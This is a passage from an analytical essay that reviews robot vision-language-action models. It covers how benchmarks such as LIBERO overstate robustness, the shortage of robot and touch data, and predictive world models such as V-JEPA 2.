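Many of the studies start from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. *LIBERO* (2023) presents it as a way to study how robots transfer knowledge from one task to later ones. Each of three ten-task suites tests one kind of knowledge, about positions, objects or goals, and another 100 tasks mix the three. Developers of VLAs now mostly fine-tune a model on demonstrations of the tasks and then test it on the same tasks instead. Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, report that the best models have success rates above 98 per cent.

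According to *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), this is a weak test because the instruction, objects, background and definition of success are the same as in training, and the starting positions differ too little for a person to see. A policy can therefore score well by repeating a memorized movement. The 1,000-row version of Connect Four had a similar flaw, since even random moves were almost always legal.

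Zhou and colleagues tested robot models by moving and altering objects, rewording instructions and changing the surroundings, with 50 trials per task. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 score above 90 per cent on the standard tasks but almost always failed when objects were moved. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero when the displacement exceeded 0.2 units in the simulator, while π0.5 could still succeed at displacements of up to about 0.4. On the goal suite, π0.5 succeeded in 38 per cent of trials with moved objects, and the other two models never did. In another test, the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, and the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood.

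*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten openly available models under seven kinds of change. Changes to the camera angle and the arm's starting pose lowered success rates the most. The table shows success rates in per cent for some of the models. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA, and π0-FAST is a version of π0 that produces movements as tokens.

| Model | No change | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Background |
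|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 92.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 67.7 |

Some of the changes were large, though Fei and colleagues call them modest. The camera could move to twice its normal distance, or swing between 15 and 75 degrees around the scene, so a slight knock to a real camera should do less harm. But real conditions rarely change one at a time, and when the team applied two changes together, OpenVLA-OFT tended to do worse than the separate results predicted. For example, if each change alone left the model with 80 per cent of its usual success, the predicted figure for both together would be 64 per cent.

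Newer results on LIBERO-Plus are better. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) cites average scores of 85.7 per cent for π0.5 and 83.9 per cent for VLANeXt. The best model in the original study, OpenVLA-OFT, averaged 69.6 per cent.

### Policies that ignore the instruction

In the table, rewording the instruction hurts performance less than changing the camera angle, partly because some models barely used the instructions. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, it did about as well on LIBERO's object suite as with the normal one. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, its success rate fell almost to zero, and models tended to still carry out the original task.

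In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in ACT (Action Chunking Transformer), a small network they trained from scratch. They compared it with π0.5, which they fine-tuned on the same 100 demonstrations of each of 28 simulated tasks. Paraphrasing the instruction changed ACT's success rate by less than 1 per cent, and replacing the instruction with random English words also made almost no difference. π0.5 used the instruction but was too sensitive to its exact wording. On two-arm tasks, paraphrasing the instruction reduced π0.5's success rate by 63.6 per cent, and replacing it with random words reduced the rate by 91.2 per cent.

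Insensitivity to wording is therefore not a sign of understanding. π0.5 did have a clear advantage when the scene looked different. Changes in colour, texture, lighting and camera position reduced ACT's success rate about three to four times as much as π0.5's. But both models failed in most trials even when nothing changed. π0.5 succeeded in 21.2 per cent of one-arm trials and 12.6 per cent of two-arm trials, compared with 29.2 and 44.5 per cent for ACT. Morgan and colleagues suggest that π0.5 may be the better generalist but the worse specialist, or that 100 demonstrations per task were too few for such a large model.

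### Faulty sensors and delayed commands

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, also disturbed the signals that a model receives and sends. They ran 93,800 trials of seven public models, with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths. GR00T-N1.7's success rate fell from 95 to 57.4 per cent on average, and π0.5's fell from 97 to 62.7 per cent.

Blocking part of the camera's view did the most harm, cutting the models' success rate to about a third of its usual level. The rate fell to 39 per cent of its usual level with false readings of the gripper's position, to 48 per cent with delayed commands, and only to 78 per cent with an extra object on the table.

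Some changes hurt certain models far more than others. Adding a distracting instruction cut two models' success almost to zero, while the other five kept around 60 per cent or more of their usual success. At the strongest setting, losing proprioception (the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper) left three models with 7 per cent or less of their usual success. The other four did about as well as they had at the mildest setting.

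### Unfamiliar objects and new combinations

Wilcox and colleagues designed MESA so that a policy could not guess the task from the scene. Every simulated scene contains several objects and several places to put them, and only the instruction determines which to use. They fine-tuned seven policies on about 7,000 one-arm and 6,800 two-arm demonstrations. They also tested OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6.1 Sol, which received no demonstrations and moved the grippers through software tools. These are the success rates in per cent.

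| Test | π0.5, one arm | π0.5, two arms | GPT-6.1 Sol, two arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised tasks | 62.8 | 68.7 | 41.2 |
| New positions or a different arm | 68.6 | 70.5 | 41.8 |
| New examples of familiar objects | 55.4 | 48.1 | 43.9 |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 46.7 | 37.5 | 34.7 |
| New categories of object | 26.4 | 18.6 | 52.4 |
| Average | 52.0 | 48.7 | 42.8 |

On matched tasks, the policies generally did worse when the objects were in new positions, though π0.5 declined relatively little. The high scores for new positions do not show that moving the objects helped, because the rows contain different tasks. Two-arm policies could often repeat a simple movement with the other arm, but they had much more trouble with hinged or sliding objects, which require precise contact.

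MESA also separates choosing the wrong task from failing to carry out the right one. If $S$ is the rate at which a policy completes the requested task and $D$ the rate at which it completes another possible task instead, its language-following rate is

$$L=\frac{S}{S+D}.$$

For π0.5 with two arms, $L$ was 92.9 per cent on practised tasks. When it failed these, it usually completed no task at all. On new categories of object, $L$ fell to 28.7 per cent, so when π0.5 completed a task, it was usually the wrong one. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 79.5 per cent on the same measure. Its weakness was movement. It succeeded in 64.1 per cent of practised pick-and-place tasks, but only 26.5 per cent of handovers between arms and 13.1 per cent of tasks with hinged or sliding objects. Differences in the mix of movements between rows may therefore explain part of its higher score on new categories.

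### Independent tests on physical robots

Simulation predicts physical performance imperfectly. When Morgan and colleagues repeated five of their tasks with a real arm, the simulated success rates accounted for only about half of the variation in the real ones ($R^2=0.49$). Simulation better predicted the relative effect of each change, with an average difference of 12.3 percentage points between simulated and real effects.

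In *RoboArena* (2025), a network of seven academic institutions compared seven policies on physical arms. Evaluators chose their own tasks and ran two policies in turn without knowing which was which, for a total of more than 600 trials. Wilcox and colleagues found that RoboArena's ranking broadly agreed with MESA's, with π0.5 first in both. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes another large evaluation on real robots, run by Dexmal and Hugging Face.

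The largest of these efforts so far is *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, autumn 2026), which collected 5,699 blinded comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, libraries, food courts and factories. It tested five VLAs and three general-purpose AI agents on four kinds of robot, without task-specific training. The agents performed about as well as the specialized VLAs, but no system completed tasks reliably.

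In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned each VLA on the same 100 demonstrations per task. GR00T N1.7 did best on a low-cost single arm, while π0.5 did best on a research arm and a two-armed robot. The rankings for different robots had an agreement score of only 0.24, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement. A model's rank before fine-tuning also did little to predict its rank afterwards. On a walking humanoid, no policy completed any of the five tasks, and the policies' average progress ranged from 13.3 to 23.2 per cent.

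Higher scores on one robot arm are therefore weak evidence of general physical ability. The result for the general-purpose agents poses a different problem for Spiegel's argument, because scaling a general model made it perform as well as models built specifically for robots.

### Long tasks and accumulated errors

The BEHAVIOR Challenge uses simulated household activities that take much longer than LIBERO's. According to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the first edition had 50 tasks that took 6.6 minutes on average, and the longest averaged 14 minutes. The 2026 edition has 100 tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, with 200 demonstrations of each. A robot's score on a task is the fraction of the goal's conditions it meets.

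*Openpi Comet* (2025) reports a score of 0.251 in the first edition and 22 of the 50 tasks completed. The 2025 winners scored 0.260. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, raised the winning model's score on the same 50 tasks to 0.371, even though the new rules allowed less time. Their full 2026 entry came ninth with a score of 0.446 but completed only 27.3 per cent of its trials.

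*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that another entry scored 0.641 and completed 454 of 1,000 trials, according to the entry's own developers. Results also vary widely by task. In three rounds of validation, the second-place system in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) made microwave popcorn in at least 90 per cent of trials but never completed a pizza.

Larchenko and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to control the robot in 14 tasks, where it averaged 0.639 and their trained policy averaged 0.108. The comparison is biased towards Astra, because the team chose tasks on which it had already done better, and it had first practised on training versions of them. But the result shows that a general model can sometimes manage a long task when a policy trained on 200 demonstrations of that task fails.

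Long tasks are difficult partly because small failure rates accumulate. If a task has $n$ steps and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of completing the task is $p^n$. With ten steps and a 96 per cent success rate at each, as with the tray of ten parts at Mercedes-Benz, that chance is about 66 per cent. To complete the same task nine times out of ten, a robot would need to succeed at each step about 99 per cent of the time.

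This is the formula LeCun used for errors in text, and it can be too pessimistic for robots as well. Higham and colleagues show π0.5 dropping a bowl after a change of camera angle, then picking it up and finishing the task. Suppose a robot notices a failed step and can still repeat it with probability $r$. If it gets one further attempt, the success rate for the step becomes

$$p'=p+(1-p)\,r\,p.$$

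With $p=0.96$ and $r=0.5$, the chance of completing ten steps rises from 66 to 81 per cent. If the robot can always try again, it rises to 98 per cent. The formula $p^n$ also underestimates how many trials succeed from start to finish when failures occur together. For example, a badly placed camera may ruin every step in some trials while the others go well.

The formula overestimates success if one mistake makes the next more likely. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that random errors of 2.5 per cent of the largest permitted command cut π0's success rate on LIBERO to 52.4 per cent, and errors of 5 per cent made it fail completely. They suggest that a mistake puts a policy in situations that its fixed set of demonstrations did not cover, where it makes more mistakes.

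In the worst case, a policy never recovers from its first mistake. If it has a small chance $\epsilon$ of making that mistake at each of $T$ movements, the expected number of bad movements is at most about $\epsilon T^2/2$, compared with $\epsilon T$ for a policy that recovers immediately. With 100 movements and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 per cent, that is about 5 bad movements instead of 0.1. The taxi model trained on shortest routes failed similarly after forced detours. A robot can avoid this if its training includes recoveries, but it can't recover from mistakes that are impossible to undo, such as breaking a glass.

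### Four explanations for the failures

Spiegel would expect robots to fail because developers join separately trained networks. The same failures could come from narrow data, missing sensors or badly designed tests, and the remedy depends on the cause.

| Explanation | What should help if it is right |
|---|---|
| Flawed benchmarks | Scenes in which the robot needs the instruction |
| Narrow fine-tuning data | More varied demonstrations |
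| Joined architecture | A shared output, or training the parts together |
| Missing sensing | Another camera or a different sensor |

Flawed benchmarks explain much of why robot policies ignore instructions. When the scene already reveals the task, a policy can learn it with little use of the instruction. In MESA, where the instruction was needed, π0.5 had a high language-following rate on practised tasks despite its joined design. But flawed benchmarks do not explain why a robot reaches for a bottle that is no longer there, a failure that LIBERO's standard test only hid.

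There is strong evidence that narrow training data causes some failures. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, without changing how its parts were joined. Its success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent with a changed camera, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent with a changed starting pose. The kind of variety also matters. Wilcox and colleagues added demonstrations of 736 more tasks, which used the same actions with different objects, and saw no consistent improvement. They kept the number of training steps the same, so a longer run might have helped more.

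The training method also affects performance. Guo and colleagues trained π0 to withstand deliberately disturbed inputs and movements, which raised its average success rate across 17 disturbances by 12.6 percentage points. On a physical arm, the gain was 30 points with 100 demonstrations.

MESA includes a comparison very close to the fair test of shared and separate outputs. Wilcox and colleagues fine-tuned the same VLM on the same two-arm demonstrations in two ways. One version wrote movements as tokens through the language output, as RT-2 did, and the other produced them with a separate flow-matching component. The version with the separate component succeeded in 30.4 per cent of trials, compared with 18.3 per cent for the shared output. It was also slightly better at following instructions for new combinations of steps (66.7 against 65.1 per cent) and new categories of object (30.1 against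 27.4 per cent). If separate decoders scattered the meaning of words, one would expect that version to do worse.

A better way of encoding movements as tokens can reverse the result. π0-FAST, which uses such an encoding, averaged 39.4 per cent on the two-arm tests, compared with 29.6 per cent for π0, which has a separate action component. But Guo and colleagues found that π0 scored 5.1 points higher than π0-FAST under the disturbances they tested. Neither design consistently did better, so a shared output does not seem to determine how reliable a robot policy is.

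The comparison tests only part of premise 4, because both versions began with the same VLM, which was itself a joined model. None of these studies compares a joined model with one trained on equal data but with text, images and actions together from the start. They include policies trained from scratch on demonstrations alone, which did badly at language. ACT ignored language, and the policy in MESA averaged 1.1 per cent success with one arm. But these networks were small and learned only by imitation, so they are not a fair test of the unified system that Spiegel proposes.

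His best evidence is that π0.5 tends to complete the wrong task when the instruction names an unfamiliar category of object, because it fails to link the word to the right action. Fine-tuning may be part of the cause. GR00T-N1.6, whose VLM stays unchanged while the action component learns, had the highest success rate of the fine-tuned policies on the two-armed version of this test, at 26.1 per cent. Wilcox and colleagues suggest that freezing the VLM preserves its knowledge of objects. That would favour keeping the VLM and the action component more separate, but GR00T also uses a different VLM, and π0.5 did better than it with one arm.

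Missing sensors can hurt performance in some cases. When the camera angle changed, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7 per cent of trials with a wrist camera and 16.8 per cent without one. Relying on an extra sensor can also be a weakness, as it was for the three models that failed without their joint readings. These experiments give little evidence about touch. Colosseum V2, for example, simulates only rigid objects and leaves out force feedback and uncertain friction, so passing all its tests would not show that a policy can hold a wet plate.

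## The shortage of physical data and the role of touch

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* cites a 2024 estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist. It adds that robotics has no equivalent public stock. People have to make most robot recordings on purpose, and few of these recordings include touch, which people rely on to hold a wet plate or tie a bag.

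### A gap of 100,000 years

The best-known measure of the shortage comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. His Science Robotics editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), compares the data used to train robots with the data used to train VLMs. According to the abstract of a talk he gave at NYU, he converts the words and images used to train a large VLM into time, at commonly accepted rates, and gets a figure on the order of 100,000 years. Van der Hoeven, in *Humanoid robots are advancing but face a massive data gap*, describes this figure as the time a person would need to read a language model's training text.

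A rough calculation gives a similar result for text alone. A large language model might plausibly be trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is about 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 86,000 years to read them.

If robots needed as many hours of movement, they would need 876 million hours of recordings. A fleet of 1,000 robots running 16 hours a day would record

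$$1{,}000\times16\times365=5.84\text{ million hours}$$

a year, so it would take 150 years. A fleet of 10,000 would take 15 years, and 100,000 robots would take about 18 months.

Existing collections are far smaller. According to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, the data company Scale AI gathered more than 100,000 hours of real-world robotics data in 2025. In November of that year, the robotics start-up Generalist AI said it had 270,000 hours and was adding 10,000 a week. At that rate, it would take nearly 1,700 years to reach 876 million hours. If its collection doubled every year instead, it would take about 12 years. Both companies sell products based on such data, and neither figure measures how much of the data is useful.

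### Hours of reading and hours of movement

The comparison treats an hour of reading and an hour of movement as equal, but they contain different amounts of data. An hour of reading at 250 words a minute covers about 20,000 tokens. A two-armed robot that receives 50 commands a second, with 14 numbers in each, produces about 2.5 million numbers in an hour, not counting its camera images. By that measure, the robot's hour contains over a hundred times as much data. But most of those numbers barely differ from the ones a fiftieth of a second earlier, and a robot that sorts brackets all day meets far fewer new situations than a reader does.

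Nobody has shown that a robot needs as much experience as a language model. An 18-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has had about 105,000 hours of experience, roughly what Scale AI collected in a year, and can wash dishes and tie a rubbish bag. This suggests that the amount of data required depends on the learner. People inherit a body and a brain that evolved for such work, so an untrained network can't realistically be expected to learn from as little. But a vision-language-action model also inherits what its vision-language model learned from the web.

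The 100,000-year figure is therefore based on how much data language models used, and robots may need much more or much less. It is a weak forecast of when robots will become skilful, but a sound reminder that nobody can download the data.

Roboticists disagree about whether to collect more data or program robots by conventional engineering. Researchers from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich set out the dispute in a companion article, according to The Robot Report. Goldberg would combine the two approaches. Engineers would first make robots reliable enough for paid work, and the robots would then record data while they did it. Goldberg co-founded two robotics companies, Ambi Robotics and Jacobi Robotics, according to 80,000 Hours, so he has a commercial interest here.

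### Brooks's case for touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, thinks developers are mostly collecting the wrong kind of data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he criticized plans to teach humanoid robots manual skills from video. Figure had announced that it would train its robots on first-person video of people at work, and press reports said Tesla was giving workers helmets and backpacks with five cameras. Video shows where fingers go but not how hard they press or what they feel.

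The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to the tiny vibrations of an object that has started to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons detect stretch and force. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match from the table, and takes about four times as long.

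She does eventually light the match, helped by sight, the feeling in the rest of her hand and a lifetime of practice. The videos show one person doing one task. They are good evidence that touch makes fine work faster and more reliable, but weaker evidence that a robot cannot do such work without it.

Brooks's second argument concerns the data a network receives. He says that the great successes of machine learning, in speech, images and text, all relied on signals that engineers had already processed to suit human senses. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands, using methods that engineers developed for telephone conversations. Touch has no such tradition, because people have never had a technology for storing, sending and replaying it.

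This history is accurate, but it doesn't show that a network needs such processing. Byte-based language models work without the usual tokens, and the multimodal network that Tong and colleagues trained on raw pixels lost only a little accuracy on questions about images. A network with enough touch data might learn a good representation on its own. Brooks's point is more persuasive as an explanation of why so little touch data exists.

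Brooks also doubts that developers are training robots to learn the right thing, because people often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust how they carry it out, instead of choosing each action from what they sense at that moment. He offers this as a possibility that needs research.

He concludes that profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. His company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he says investors have asked why it builds them when humanoids will soon do the work. In his predictions for 2026, he added that deployed robots would remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036.

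Some robot-learning researchers answered with demonstrations. Brooks had cited his colleague Benjie Holson's list of challenges that an eight-year-old could do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence fine-tuned a model on several of them. Its robots had cameras and simple grippers but no touch sensors, and they made a peanut butter sandwich, used a key and washed a greasy pan. This counts against a strong reading of Brooks, that contact tasks are impossible without touch. His broader claim about general dexterity remains largely intact, because the company trained the model for the chosen tasks.

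Results with robot hands have so far been closer to what he expected. Gemini Robotics 2, for example, had mostly low success rates with five-fingered hands. Humanoid Guide reports that Google DeepMind itself called this kind of manipulation challenging.

### Teleoperation, video and simulation

Most VLAs depend on recordings of teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely, because these recordings match what the robot can physically do. But each hour of data takes an hour of a robot's time and an hour of an operator's. Construction Physics adds that the controls are clumsy and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful. Operators usually feel little or nothing of what the robot touches, so they can demonstrate only skills that need almost no sense of touch. Holson estimates from videos that the resulting robots are accurate to between one and three centimetres, which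 is enough to fold a towel.

Better equipment can recover some of the missing information. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that fixes a robot hand to a glove, about ten centimetres from the wearer's own hand. The robot fingers copy the wearer's finger movements and record touch, and the wearer feels some of the forces on their joints. The device still doesn't record what the wearer's skin feels.

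Video of people is much cheaper than robot data and covers many more places and objects. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that adding it to training nearly doubled a model's performance in situations that had appeared only in the human video. The benefit appeared only after the model had trained on sufficiently varied robot data. Video therefore seems to supplement robot data more than replace it, at least with the methods of that time.

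Simulation can produce almost any number of hours of experience. By 2019, the driverless-car company Waymo had driven 10 million miles on real roads and 10 billion in simulation. That year OpenAI used about 13,000 years of simulated experience to train a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. By Goldberg's measure, this single project had closed 13 per cent of the gap, but the hand learned only one skill with one object, and it was unreliable. It solved the hardest scrambles in 20 per cent of attempts and easier ones in 60 per cent.

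The simulated physics limits what such training can teach. It is accurate enough for walking, which Figure's humanoid learned this way, but much less accurate for grasping, especially with soft objects. A policy that works in simulation may therefore fail on a real robot. OpenAI's team tried to get around this with domain randomization, which means varying friction and other properties at random during training in the hope that the real values fall within the range. This can make a policy tolerate an unknown friction, but it can't add a physical effect that the simulator leaves out.

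Google DeepMind used a newer version of the idea for Gemini Robotics 2.5. Infobae reports that the company's general model, Gemini 4 Argon, builds a detailed digital copy of a scene from real camera recordings and generates thousands of simulated trials in it. Developers combine the simulated trials with real demonstrations, and the company says robots now learn new tasks in weeks instead of months. The report doesn't compare success rates with and without the simulated trials, so how much they contribute is unknown.

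### Robots that collect their own data

Robots can also learn from their own attempts. Around 2016 Google ran a room of robot arms that practised grasping while a program scored each attempt. More recently, Physical Intelligence placed robots in a chocolate factory near its offices, where they record data while they work. Many roboticists hope for a "flywheel", in which working robots produce data that improves the models, and the better models make customers want more robots.

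Very few robots with learned policies do paid work yet, and those that do repeat the same movements in nearly the same conditions. Ten thousand robots sorting brackets would meet Goldberg's target in 15 years, but the data would include nothing about handling towels. Failed attempts also provide useful data, but they take time and sometimes break dishes.

### Recording touch

None of these methods supplies much touch data, so several groups have begun to record it directly. They had almost no existing data to start from. Rich Walker, the director of Shadow Robot, which made the hand in OpenAI's cube experiment, told Smith in *Handle with care* that "vision had the advantage of YouTube". Zaki Hussein of Touchlab, which develops touch sensing, explained in the same article that cameras are a poor substitute because a hand blocks the camera's view as it closes around an object. Both men sell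 equipment for touch, but Hussein's point is easy to check by picking something up.

KultureGeek's *Robotique : l'intelligence tactile pourrait donner aux robots un véritable sens du toucher*, which relays a report in IEEE Spectrum, gives the sizes of three collections. 杨 (2026) reports in *Sharpa 发布 SharpaDex v1.0 触觉操作数据集* that the Chinese manufacturer Sharpa released a fourth in October 2026.

| Collection | Hours | Contents |
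|---|---|---|
| T-Rex (Berkeley, Nvidia and others) | 100 | Grasping, wiping, pouring and turning objects |
| SharpaDex v1.0 | 300 | 59 tasks, with images and forces from the fingertips |
| Tsinghua University | Over 3,000 | Data from 21 types of touch sensor |
| Fudan University and NeoteAI | Over 30,000 | Combined vision and touch |

Even the largest dataset amounts to less than three and a half years of continuous recording. The recordings also include time without touch. In SharpaDex, at least one fingertip is touching something for about 195 of the 300 hours, and both hands are in contact for 55.

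Touch data is harder to pool because sensors follow no common standard. Any colour camera produces a grid of coloured points, but one touch sensor may photograph how a soft fingertip deforms while another measures force at a few places. The Tsinghua team is trying to find a common representation for its 21 types of sensor. If that works, a robot could learn from recordings made with another robot's sensors.

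*T-Rex*, by Niu, Liu and colleagues including Goldberg, provides the clearest sign that small amounts of touch data can help. Their system has one component that plans the movement and another, running four times as fast, that corrects the grip when it detects pressure or slipping. This is close to Brooks's suggestion that touch should adjust a plan. KultureGeek reports that the system succeeded in an average of 65 per cent of trials across 12 real tasks, nearly twice the rate of the best VLA in the comparison. T-Rex also has its own architecture and training data, so touch may not account for the whole difference.

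Gemini Robotics 2.5 may have had tactile training too. Infobae reports that the model's developers used a Chinese dataset with 5,000 hours of manipulation to build a sense of touch shared between different robots. The article doesn't name the dataset or say how much it improved the results. If the report is correct, this would be the first sign of touch data in a leading general robot model, but a single press report is weak evidence.

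### Scaling laws for robots

A scaling law would help in judging the shortage by showing how much each extra hour of data improves performance. In October 2024, Fanqi Lin and colleagues at Tsinghua University published one of the first careful attempts to find one. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and tested the resulting policies over 15,000 times on real robots, mainly on pouring water and putting a computer mouse in its place. Performance in unfamiliar surroundings followed an approximate power law in the number of environments and objects in the training data. Once there were enough demonstrations for each environment and object, further demonstrations improved performance very little.

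Four people could collect enough data in one afternoon for a policy to succeed about 90 per cent of the time with new objects in new places. If that is 20 hours of work, ten thousand tasks of similar difficulty would need 200,000 hours, less than Generalist AI said it had a year later. This calculation shows how much Goldberg's total could shrink if robots collected varied rather than repetitive data. It isn't a serious estimate of what general skill requires, because most household tasks are longer than placing a mouse, and cooking or repairing a car combines many tasks.

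Generalist AI presented its own scaling law with a model called GEN-0 in November 2025. The company reported that prediction error on later tasks fell as a power law as it added training data, and that a model with a billion parameters stopped benefiting from new data while models of about 7 billion and above continued to improve. This resembles the early results for language, and the dataset was far larger than Lin's. However, the company mainly measured error in predicting the next action. A policy can predict a demonstrator's movements more accurately and still drop the plate, much as a lower loss on text doesn't guarantee a better score on a particular test. Generalist AI also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since the law suggests that the company with the most data will have the best robots.

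In Physical Intelligence's folding experiment with π0.7, Ai and colleagues found that more recordings reliably helped only when the recordings had quality labels. People have to supply some of those labels, so robot data takes work to judge as well as to collect. Variety also mattered for π0.7, as it did for Lin's policies, so hours of recording alone are a poor measure of robot data.

### Whether the shortage counts against joined networks

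The shortage supports Spiegel's near-term forecast better than it supports premise 4. A joined network and a unified one would both need recordings of hands at work, which the web doesn't provide. The unified network may even need more physical data. A VLA can learn what a teapot is from captioned pictures and use its robot data to learn to pour, whereas a network that learned only through a body would have to learn both from physical experience.

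The design could still matter if joined networks needed more data to learn the same skill. Premise 4 gives a reason to expect this, because a system whose parts form mismatched concepts might need extra examples to reconcile them. The evidence so far doesn't show that joined networks need more data. For text and images, Shukor and colleagues found that networks with and without a separate image encoder improved at almost the same rate as computation increased. No one has published a comparable test for touch.

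Developers are adding touch by attaching another part to existing models. Le Fil Robotique's *SimpleTouch* (2026) describes a "tactile expert" attached to π0.5. The expert uses a separately trained touch encoder that stays fixed, and learns to produce actions and predict what the sensors will report next. This is the kind of patchwork that Spiegel criticizes, but it is also a practical response to scarcity, since a laboratory with a hundred hours of touch data has too little to retrain the whole model.

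The shortage of touch data undermines one of the scaling camp's hopes, that bigger models trained on the existing internet will also acquire manual skill. Spiegel's proposal to start from a body that interacts with its environment would at least include touch in the data from the start. But a robot in the real world can collect only one hour of experience per hour, whatever network controls it, so the fleet calculation applies to his approach too.

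## World models learned from video and interaction

Video of the physical world is plentiful, unlike robot recordings. It shows what tends to happen next, such as a pushed cup sliding across a table, but it doesn't record motor commands, so a policy can't just imitate it. A network that has learned such regularities from video may need only a little robot data to learn what a robot's movements will cause. The result would be a physical world model, which Spiegel says text prediction cannot provide.

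### Choosing actions by prediction

A robot can use a world model for control by repeating five steps.

1. An encoder turns the current camera image into an embedding.
2. The world model predicts the embedding that would follow each of many candidate action sequences.
3. The program measures how far each prediction is from the goal.
4. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence.
5. The camera takes a new image, and the cycle starts again.

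Engineers call this model-predictive control. Let $z_k$ be the embedding of the current image, $s_k$ the present position of the robot's hand, and $z_g$ the embedding of a picture of the goal. If $P$ is the world model, the chosen actions are

$$(a_1^*,\dots,a_T^*)=\underset{a_1,\dots,a_T}{\arg\min}\ \lVert P(a_1,\dots,a_T;\,s_k,z_k)-z_g\rVert_1 .$$

The bars with subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries in two lists of numbers. $T$ is the horizon, the number of actions ahead that the model evaluates.

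A computer can't try every action, so it often uses the cross-entropy method, which narrows a random search in rounds. Suppose the gripper has to move 10 centimetres to the right, and the first random candidates are moves of −6, −1, 3, 8 and 12 centimetres. The model predicts that the last two will end closest to the goal. The program averages them to get 10 and draws the next candidates from near that value.

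Acting on only the first step of each plan limits the damage from a bad prediction, because the next plan starts from a real image. Planning many steps ahead is still difficult. The model has to predict from its own earlier predictions, so errors build up. The number of possible action sequences also grows exponentially, reaching ten billion for ten steps with ten choices at each.

### Predicting pixels or representations

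A generative world model predicts the video itself. Yann LeCun proposed an alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in his 2022 position paper "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence". JEPA predicts an embedding of what will happen, without generating the video.

LeCun prefers JEPAs to generative models mainly because much of what a camera records is both unpredictable and irrelevant. Nobody can forecast how every leaf on a tree will move, and a robot walking past the tree doesn't need that forecast. A generative model still has to use some of its capacity on the leaves, because its training loss covers every part of the picture. A JEPA can leave them out of the embedding and represent only the path of a moving object. Its predictions also take less computation, which helps when a planner needs thousands of them.

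Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the version that Meta trained on video, with LeCun among the authors. Training hides parts of a video and minimizes

$$\lVert P(\Delta,E(x))-\bar E(y)\rVert_1,$$

where $x$ is the visible part, $y$ is the full video, $\Delta$ marks the hidden positions and $E$ is the encoder. An encoder could cheat by giving every video the same embedding, which would make the error zero and the embeddings useless. To prevent this, the target encoder $\bar E$ is a slowly updated average of earlier versions of $E$, and training doesn't adjust the target directly to make it easier to predict.

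The survey *World Models* (2026) describes JEPA as a move from "generative" to "predictive" learning. The labels are a little misleading, since video generators also predict, but they reflect the disagreement about what a model should predict.

One weakness of LeCun's argument is that a robot may need some of the details that are hard for a network to predict. Whether a wet plate will slip is hard to predict from images, but the robot should at least represent the possibility. A planner can't use information that the encoder has dropped. Some VLMs inherited blind spots from CLIP in this way.

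Deva Ramanan takes the opposite side in the white paper by Kataoka and colleagues. He bets that generative models will "take-over" representation learning and make methods such as JEPA unnecessary, because image and video generators have learned so much from pixels alone and improve steadily with data and scale. In the same paper, Robert Geirhos of Google DeepMind argues that generating a scene leaves a network fewer shortcuts than labeling it. A network can label a photograph "cow" just by detecting grass, but to generate the scene it must get the cow, the light and the shadows right.

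Geirhos is right that generation is a demanding exercise, but LeCun objects that much of the difficulty lies in things a robot doesn't need. Cost also favours LeCun's position. Ramanan himself says that OpenAI discontinued its video generator Sora, apparently because it was too expensive to run, and he wants generative models to become much more efficient. Robots provide one way to test which design works better.

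### V-JEPA 2: a million hours of video and 62 hours of robots

Meta trained V-JEPA 2's encoder, which has about 1 billion parameters, on more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images. None of this data included actions. At that stage the network could fill in missing parts of a video but couldn't predict the effect of a command, so it wasn't a world model in the sense used here.

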